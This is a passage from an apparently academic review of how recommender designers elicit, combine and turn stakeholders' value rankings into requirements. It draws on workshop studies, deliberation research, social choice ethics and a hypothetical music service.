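Average closeness hardly changed, from 0.61 before the discussion of values to 0.63 after it. This means that the average number of pairs a participant had in a different order fell from 1.17 to 1.11. However, some groups moved apart and others came together.

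Larger groups seemed to benefit more. In groups of seven or more, closeness rose from 0.54 to 0.61, while in groups of five or fewer it fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Pigmans suggests that large groups need structured discussion more. But extreme scores tend to move towards the average when people answer again, even without a discussion. The five discussion topics also fit that pattern, as closeness fell in the two topics where it had been highest and rose in the other three. No groups ranked twice without a discussion, so the two explanations can't be separated.

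Participants' own reports were more positive. Of the 380 who returned a complete survey, 72% said they understood other people's perspectives better, and none said they understood them less. Pigmans's figures also make it possible to compare groups that converged with groups that didn't:

| Members' rankings | Share of all respondents | Of these, reported more understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Moved apart | 36% | 81% |
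| Did not change | 25% | 72% |
| Moved closer | 39% | 64% |

People reported better understanding most often in the groups whose members' views had moved apart. A design team that judged a workshop by whether participants agreed at the end would have counted those groups as failures. However, the survey can't show whether participants actually understood one another, because nobody tested what they had learned.

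### Agreeing on facts

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) came out of a different kind of workshop. It brought together 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, including former employees of an eighth platform. The organisers had drafted 20 propositions about ranking, which the group spent eight hours discussing and refining in search of consensus. The conversation was off the record. The paper sets out the propositions with whatever public evidence the team could find for each, and describes practice up to early 2024.

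Nearly all the propositions are claims about what happens when a platform changes its ranking. One is that giving weight to item quality often increases long-term retention. Two people can accept this for different reasons, since a manager may want retention for the revenue and a researcher may want better information for voters.

Agreeing on facts can still end an argument that seems to be about values. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more items than others. A manager who cared only about activity might have wanted to drop the measures for everyone, while a colleague who cared about quality objected. But after two years, the users without the measures were less active than the rest. Knowing that, both would keep the measures without changing their priorities.

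Other facts don't settle the argument. The participants reported that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One person could conclude that wellbeing needn't affect the ranking much, while another could point out, as the paper does, that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for one user in ten. The participants disagreed about how often that happens. Some said their platforms frequently saw large differences between countries, ages, or heavy and light users, while others thought such differences were rare.

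Even the factual claims depend on prior judgements. Cunningham and colleagues define quality as a score with a clear good or bad direction, so someone must first decide that sensational videos belong at the bad end. No ordinary users or item providers were represented, and they might have judged such videos differently.

It is also unclear how much the discussion changed anyone's mind, since the paper doesn't record what participants believed beforehand. Jonathan Stray, one of its authors, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that in some sense they were "just documenting conventional wisdom", though few outsiders knew it. But he also mentioned one discovery, that two other platforms at the workshop treated political posts much as Facebook did. Facebook was known to have reduced the influence of predicted comments and shares on such posts, but companies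 rarely tell one another about these practices.

At the later workshop that Sigerson and colleagues described, experts could likewise agree that platforms put long-term business outcomes first without approving of it.

### Other reasons why people change their answers

Facilitators can steer a discussion without meaning to. In the two water workshops, researchers led the conversation and then assessed its effects. At the Rotterdam summit, each group had its own chairperson, and Pigmans suggests that differences in their skill may partly explain why results varied between topics. Organisers could estimate the chairperson's effect by assigning chairpersons to groups at random and having each lead several groups.

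Status matters most when some participants have power over others. An engineer may say she agrees with a product manager about retention because he decides whether her project goes ahead. Pigmans tried to limit such effects by giving everyone a turn to speak and keeping the rankings secret. In the food project, 13 of 15 participants gave staff the largest share of the votes, and 14 put donors last or joint last, including the donors themselves. They had sensible reasons, since staff run the service and donors are no longer involved once the food has left the building. But people may also defer to whoever is in charge, and the voting shares would look the same either way.

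Conformity normally draws a group's answers together, so it is a poor explanation for the workshop on medicines, where the rankings moved apart. It could still have influenced some of the Rotterdam groups, because an average can barely move even when some groups gave in to a confident speaker and others split. A second private ranking a few weeks later would help to distinguish lasting agreement from politeness on the day.

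New information is harder to rule out as a cause of the changes in ranking. Pigmans had participants list arguments for and against each solution before the first ranking, so the later changes don't come only from hearing the options explained. But people also learn facts while they discuss values. One participant in the workshop on sinking land said the discussion had made the urgency of the problem clearer. Someone who learns that a problem is urgent can change her ranking even if her values stay the same, and reading a leaflet might have had the same effect.

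Participants may also say what they think will please the organisers, since people who spend a day at a summit on mutual understanding know which answer is hoped for. In the food project, the researchers who interviewed participants had also built the system, and one donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust them. The volunteer who lost trust in the organisation said so, which suggests that politeness didn't determine every answer. Asking participants to predict one another's rankings would be a better test than asking whether they had learned something, because they can't predict correctly just by being agreeable.

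Participants in the workshop on ranking signals had often found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get significantly different answers. Group discussion may lead people to interpret the first question as the second, even if the researcher words it the same way before and after.

### Studies with a comparison group

The best controlled evidence from 2026 comes from outside recommender design. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses two large online deliberations across 32 countries, with 6,342 people in 2022 and 1,529 in 2023, and compares participants with people who only answered the surveys. Its authors wanted to know whether discussion reshuffles who agrees with whom. Suppose four people rate their support for a rule from 0 to 10:

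| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| After, if everyone moves up together | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| After, if Ana and Cleo change places | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

In the second row, the average rises but the four people stay in the same order. In the third, the average and spread are the same as at the start, so a measure of polarisation would show no change, even though Ana and Cleo have swapped sides. The study measures changes in people's order with a rank correlation between their answers before and after discussion. The correlation is 1 in the second row and 0 in the third.

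On 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, the correlation between people's earlier and later answers was lower among those who had deliberated than among those who had only answered surveys. So taking part did more than shift everyone's opinions in the same direction. Answering twice doesn't by itself explain the difference, but the information participants received along the way could. A lower correlation also doesn't show whether people's new opinions were better considered than their old ones.

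A good one-to-one interview can produce some of the changes that researchers might attribute to group discussion. After the one-to-one interviews in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, 48% of participants preferred the feed built from their answers and 29% preferred the standard one. A test of group discussion should therefore include, for comparison, people who think the question through on their own with the same amount of time and help as the groups get.

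Researchers have also studied the reverse effect, in which a feed changes a group's beliefs. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with about 1,500 participants, simple changes to the selection and order of posts affected people's beliefs. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026), an algorithm designed to bridge political divides increased consensus between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Another made their factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did. The order in which a chairperson calls on speakers can presumably affect a group's beliefs too.

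No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether discussion changes how people prioritize values in a recommender. The music service would be a good setting for one. Researchers could form mixed groups of listeners, artists and label staff, and have each person privately divide the 100 playlist places among Ana, Ben and Cleo. Half the groups, chosen at random, would then discuss the division, while members of the other groups would read the same arguments alone. Everyone would divide the places again that day and a month later, and guess how the other kinds of stakeholder had divided them. A convincing study would need many groups because people in a discussion influence one another, so 20 groups of eight would provide closer to 20 independent observations than to 160.

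## Whether a ranking of values can settle a design

Suppose the music service runs that study and gets a clear result. A month after the discussions, listeners, artists and label staff still put autonomy first, relevance second and revenue third. The engineers now have to build something. The argument for treating the ranking as their instructions has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The researchers asked the right people.
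2. Their method captured those people's considered priorities.
3. The individual priorities combine into one order.
4. Designers can turn that order into requirements.
5. Therefore, the design should follow the ranking.

All four premises are open to doubt. Even if they are true, the conclusion also requires the moral premise that a service ought to do what the people it affects consider important.

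### Whose priorities count

Before a group can rank values, someone must decide who belongs to it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the problem of standing. He writes about AI systems that would act on society's combined ethical views, but the same problem arises in a survey about a recommender. A vote can't solve it, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

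Inviting everyone isn't possible either. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and future generations can't answer. Others have to speak for them, as Kiva's staff did for borrowers. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, suggest asking the earliest participants which groups are missing. This gives the company less control over who is invited, although the company usually still sends the first invitations.

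Settling a design also requires deciding how much each participant's stake counts. For example, a rule that gives unknown artists more places in playlists might deprive each of 1,000 listeners of one song a month that they would have liked, and earn each of ten artists a week's rent. If everyone gets one vote, the rule loses by 1,000 to 10. It wins only if an artist's stake counts more than 100 times as much as a listener's; at 150 times, it wins by 1,500 to 1,000.

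AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, supports unequal weights. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Equal votes are weighted too, since giving every vote a weight of one treats a week's rent as no more important than a song. This is one reply to the objection that organisers who choose the weights can produce any result they like.

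People with a lot at stake often have little influence. A product manager may lose nothing under either rule and still be able to change the playlists, while an unknown singer can't find out why her song disappeared. The HERMES project gave some such groups priority in recruiting, which partly offsets their lack of influence outside the workshop. The manager should still take part, because she knows what the service can build and afford. That knowledge is a reason to believe her about costs, but a much weaker reason to give her priorities extra weight. Burke and colleagues recommend a risk analysis where recommendations could affect some stakeholders more seriously than others, so a team could estimate the stakes before it debates weights.

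### What the answers leave out

How people rank options depends on which options they have and the circumstances they are in. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines how this affected school assignment in San Francisco. From 2011, families ranked as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those preferences as efficiently as it could. The district wanted diverse classrooms and fair access to good schools, but the system made segregation worse, and in 2018 the district's board voted to redesign it.

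Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and analysed the district's policy documents. Finding out about schools took a lot of time, and parents relied on one another's advice. Well-off white parents described a strong preference among their peers for the same few schools. A lack of school buses ruled out many schools for parents without a car. Such a parent might rank the nearest school first because there is no bus, which could make her seem to care more about convenience than teaching. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which no ranking of existing schools could express.

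An artist's ranking can mislead in the same way. A singer might rank exposure above pay because every service offers similarly poor rates, so exposure is the only thing she can hope to improve.

A defender of rankings could answer that researchers should ask about values instead of options. Robertson and Salehi similarly suggest that families could weight factors such as distance and language programmes. But somebody still has to choose the factors, and they think the community should discuss that choice. They still consider preference surveys useful where participants have fairly equal power and resources, citing the food-donation project WeBuildAI.

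Recommenders can also shape the priorities that people later use to judge them. Suppose a service rarely plays local music. After five years, its listeners know little local music and rank it low, and the service cites their ranking as a reason to keep playing so little. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how people with few opportunities can become reconciled to having little. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could also deliberately manipulate a society's values to bias the systems that follow those values.

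But outside influences such as parents, friends and the radio shape everyone's tastes. If that disqualified a priority, no one's priorities would count. The service could at least measure its own influence by randomly assigning new listeners to a version with a lot of local music or one with very little, then asking both groups to rank their priorities six months later. If the rankings differed, the service could not treat listeners' approval of either version as independent support for it.

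The way people are asked can also change their answer, as it did for one employee in WeBuildAI. Baum (2020) cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6%, which means valuing later gains more than immediate ones, to infinity, which means not valuing later gains at all. Much of that range seems to come from differences in how the rates were measured. A music service that wants to weigh tonight's enjoyment against tomorrow's tiredness could have the same problem. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) found that different ethical theories encourage people to take different perspectives on the same technology. Researchers can use several methods and put more trust in priorities that stay the same across them.

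### Combining people who disagree

Majority votes can produce cycles, in which every option loses to another, and some people refuse to trade one value for another at all. Any method that produces an answer therefore has to overrule someone. For example, one listener may insist that the service must never withhold a song someone asks for, and another that it must never play songs that glorify self-harm. Baum points out that such views would have infinite strength in opposite directions.

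Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doesn't think a better moral theory would end such disputes. Even someone who found the true theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology anyway would impose it on them. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles and discusses three.

People may already agree on a principle for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Listeners might want labels on paid recommendations so that they can trust their playlists, and artists might want them so that rivals can't quietly buy places. But people may also use the same word for a principle and mean different things by it. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially in how they interpreted them.

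Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or moral beliefs. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In the music service, narrowing the gap would help unknown artists. However, the economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for the highest average welfare, which would probably favour listeners because they far outnumber artists.

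The remaining approach is to add up people's views or let them vote, which has the difficulties already described. In the abstract of a January 2025 talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel argues that AI systems should follow principles that come from fair processes, because someone must be able to justify the systems to the people they affect.

Baum is less convinced that a process can settle a design. He distinguishes three reasons for consulting society. The first is to spare designers from making ethical decisions, which consultation can't do because they still choose whom to ask, how to measure the answers and how to combine them. The second is that a crowd may judge better than an individual, but "better" requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd. The third is that people should have a say in what affects them. Baum accepts a weak form of this last reason, because consultation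 reduces how much designers impose their own views but doesn't eliminate it.

### From what people value to what a service should do

Suppose researchers survey every employer on a job site, and all of them sincerely consider it important to hire people of the same race as their current staff. Even though the survey is complete and unanimous, the site shouldn't hide vacancies from people of other races. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes what people find important from what they have reason to value, and also uses discrimination as his example. Gabriel agrees with Friedman and colleagues that facts alone don't entail values, and gives as a reason that people can be mistaken.

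San Francisco is a less extreme case. According to Robertson and Salehi, its schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got into their family's first choice. A lack of buses explains some of those choices, but not those of well-off parents. The district could have satisfied every family's preferences and still failed to meet its own goals.

A defender of participation can supply the missing moral premise by arguing that people who live with a system have a right to a say in it, just as citizens have a right to vote even when they vote unwisely. No survey can prove this, but anyone who believes in democracy already accepts something similar. She could add that listeners know things about their lives that engineers don't. And if the company ignored the ranking, the design would still reflect somebody's priorities, most likely the product manager's.

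These are good answers, but they don't show that the service must always follow the ranking. Elections work within limits such as constitutional rights, and similarly the employers couldn't authorise discrimination, however many voted for it. A vote also has less authority if many of the people it affects couldn't take part. The defender has still shown that a company needs a good reason to depart from a fairly produced ranking, which many companies would not concede.

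Someone then has to judge whether a reason is good enough. Van de Poel doesn't want to leave that judgment to designers or their clients, and suggests that people examine the proposed values together. Baum doubts that groups reason better than individuals, because groups are prone to groupthink and much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. A company could ask individuals for written objections before the group meets.

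### Turning autonomy into a requirement

"Autonomy first" is too abstract for an engineer to build. Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, uses a values hierarchy to make such a value more specific. It has three levels. Values are the most general statements of what is desirable, norms state what respecting a value means in a particular setting, and design requirements tell engineers what to make. For the music service, it might look like this:

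| Level | Content | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Autonomy: listeners direct their own listening | Whether autonomy means having more options or being free from steering |
| Norm | Listeners can see and correct what the service assumes about their tastes | Whether correcting assumptions matters more than switching them off |
| Requirement | An editable profile lists every inferred interest; listeners can add or delete interests, and the next playlist reflects the change | How detailed the list is, and what happens if nobody edits it |

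Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for. If the profile is really meant to give advertisers better data, it serves revenue, even if the project documents describe it as supporting autonomy.

The steps down the hierarchy are not deductions, as *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) notes, so someone can accept the value and reject the requirement without contradicting herself. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, also starts from autonomy but arrives at different requirements: showing users all their options and explaining the advantages and disadvantages of each. The hierarchy is still useful because it records every step, so a listener who dislikes the profile can say exactly where she disagrees.

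A team also has to check that the profile works as intended. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (2020) proposes measuring autonomy with methods from self-determination theory, a psychological theory that treats autonomy as a basic human need. However, questionnaires alone could mislead. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing could increase users' satisfaction, and other research in which users did not notice even large effects of working controls. The team should also delete "country music" from some test profiles and count the country songs in the next playlist.

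Other values can count for or against the profile, depending on what people mean by them. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the service should collect as little as possible and perhaps have no profile. If it means control over one's data, an editable profile is close to what privacy requires. If it means that information should go only where people find it appropriate, the service may keep the profile but must not pass it to an insurer. The engineers couldn't tell which of these to build from privacy's place in the ranking.

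### Two designs that fit the same ranking

Even if everyone agrees on the meanings, several designs can satisfy the same order. Suppose one team builds the editable profile. Another stores no profile and has listeners choose a recommendation method at the start of each session. These scores out of ten are invented:

| | Autonomy | Relevance | Revenue | Total with weights 3, 2, 1 | Total with weights 8, 2, 1 |
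|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable profile | 7 | 7 | 5 | 40 | 75 |
| Choice each session | 8 | 4 | 5 | 37 | 77 |

Both sets of weights put autonomy first, relevance second and revenue third, but the lighter weight on autonomy favours the profile and the heavier one favours the choice each session. The ranking would decide between the two designs only if "first" meant that no gain in relevance could justify any loss of autonomy, and few participants are likely to have meant that.

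Designers who use thresholds have just as much room to interpret a ranking. Burke and colleagues describe a simulated recommender that picks the most profitable items from those whose predicted rating meets a minimum. With a minimum of 4.9, it has few items to choose from, so relevance is high and profit can't rise much. With a minimum of 3.0, it finds more profitable items, but users reject many of them. Profit peaks at a minimum of 4.5. One company could choose 4.9 and another 4.5, and both could say that they put relevance before revenue, even though the second chose its minimum to maximize profit.

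Metrics add another choice. If the goal is to help artists build an audience, the service could count how often it recommends them. Burke and colleagues suggest a different measure for an artist *r*:

audience building = (new listeners who heard a recommended song by *r* to the end) / (size of *r*'s existing audience)

Recommending Cleo only to her fans would raise the count but leave this measure at zero, so they want the stakeholders concerned to check whether each metric represents their goals.

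More detailed data, such as how much relevance people would give up for a particular gain in autonomy, would narrow the choice considerably, but it would no longer be just a ranking. The same gap exists in language model training. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how the people who judge a model's answers implicitly prioritise some principles over others when the principles conflict or are ambiguous.

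People can also agree on a design without agreeing on a ranking. A listener might want the editable profile for the sake of autonomy, an engineer because corrections improve predictions, and an artist because fans could add her by name. Van de Poel regards this as another kind of overlapping consensus, on requirements instead of values. He also describes a method that sorts features into "value flows" and "value dams". Most stakeholders want value flows, so designers should usually include them. Some stakeholders strongly oppose value dams, so designers should avoid them. The method protects minorities, but it could also let a powerful label block any feature that helps independent artists. Similarly, Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may mostly reflect the views of the powerful.

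### Sharing the later decisions

If so many decisions come after the ranking, the people who did the ranking could help make them too. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues at Delft offer a way to organise this in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022). They arrange values in a circle like Schwartz's, with privacy next to security and opposite explainability, with which it tends to conflict. They break each value down into criteria, and then into signs that people can check, such as a measurement, a working practice or something visible to users. They also match ways of presenting this information to kinds of stakeholder, because a developer and a customer need different explanations.

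The framework can show a group where to expect conflict, but the group still has to negotiate the outcome. Yurrita and colleagues built the circle mainly from documents and reviews on AI ethics and illustrated it with life insurance applications, so the conflicts it shows between values may not hold for every recommender. For example, if listeners can edit their profiles, explaining what the service has inferred also gives them control over their data, so privacy and explainability conflict only if privacy means secrecy.

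Ekstrand and colleagues go further and argue that users, item providers and others should design recommenders together with the professionals. In the usual process, designers set the goals, and users mostly appear as test subjects whose clicks show which version did better. The researchers describe four levels of participation:

| Level | What stakeholders can do | In the music service |
|---|---|---|
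| Consultation | Give opinions | Rank the values |
| Involvement | Contribute to some decisions | Comment on a draft of the profile |
| Participation | Guide the design and help set the agenda | Decide what the profile should contain |
| Co-production | Have an equal say in goals and outcomes | Help decide whether the service launches it |

By this standard, a ranking exercise on its own is consultation, however carefully the researchers run it. At the highest level, stakeholders have as much authority as the designers to decide whether the evaluation shows that a system is fit to release.

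Ekstrand and colleagues propose a programme for future work but do not test it, and they acknowledge several difficulties. Participants may want incompatible things. Many effects are statistical, so nobody can tell from one playlist, or even from all of one listener's playlists, whether artists are getting a fair chance. The metrics can confuse even experienced designers. They expect the approach to start with small systems for well-defined uses, such as helping teachers find reading material, because a manageable design group could hardly represent a worldwide audience.

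Better tools could help with the statistics. In 2014, a doctoral candidate showed San Francisco's school officials simulations of a proposal to give local children higher priority than children from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations indicated that the change would hinder fair access, and the officials rejected it. Robertson and Salehi want families to have such tools too. A music service could let artists and listeners try different minimum ratings and see the effects on playlists and royalties before they choose one.

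Simulations won't remove the conflict with profit, which Ekstrand and colleagues consider one of the most immediate conflicts. Suppose the artists and listeners see the results and want a minimum rating of 4.9, while the company wants the more profitable 4.5. If the company has only consulted them, it can still choose 4.5, but if it has given them an equal say, it has to persuade them, accept less profit or leave the system as it is.
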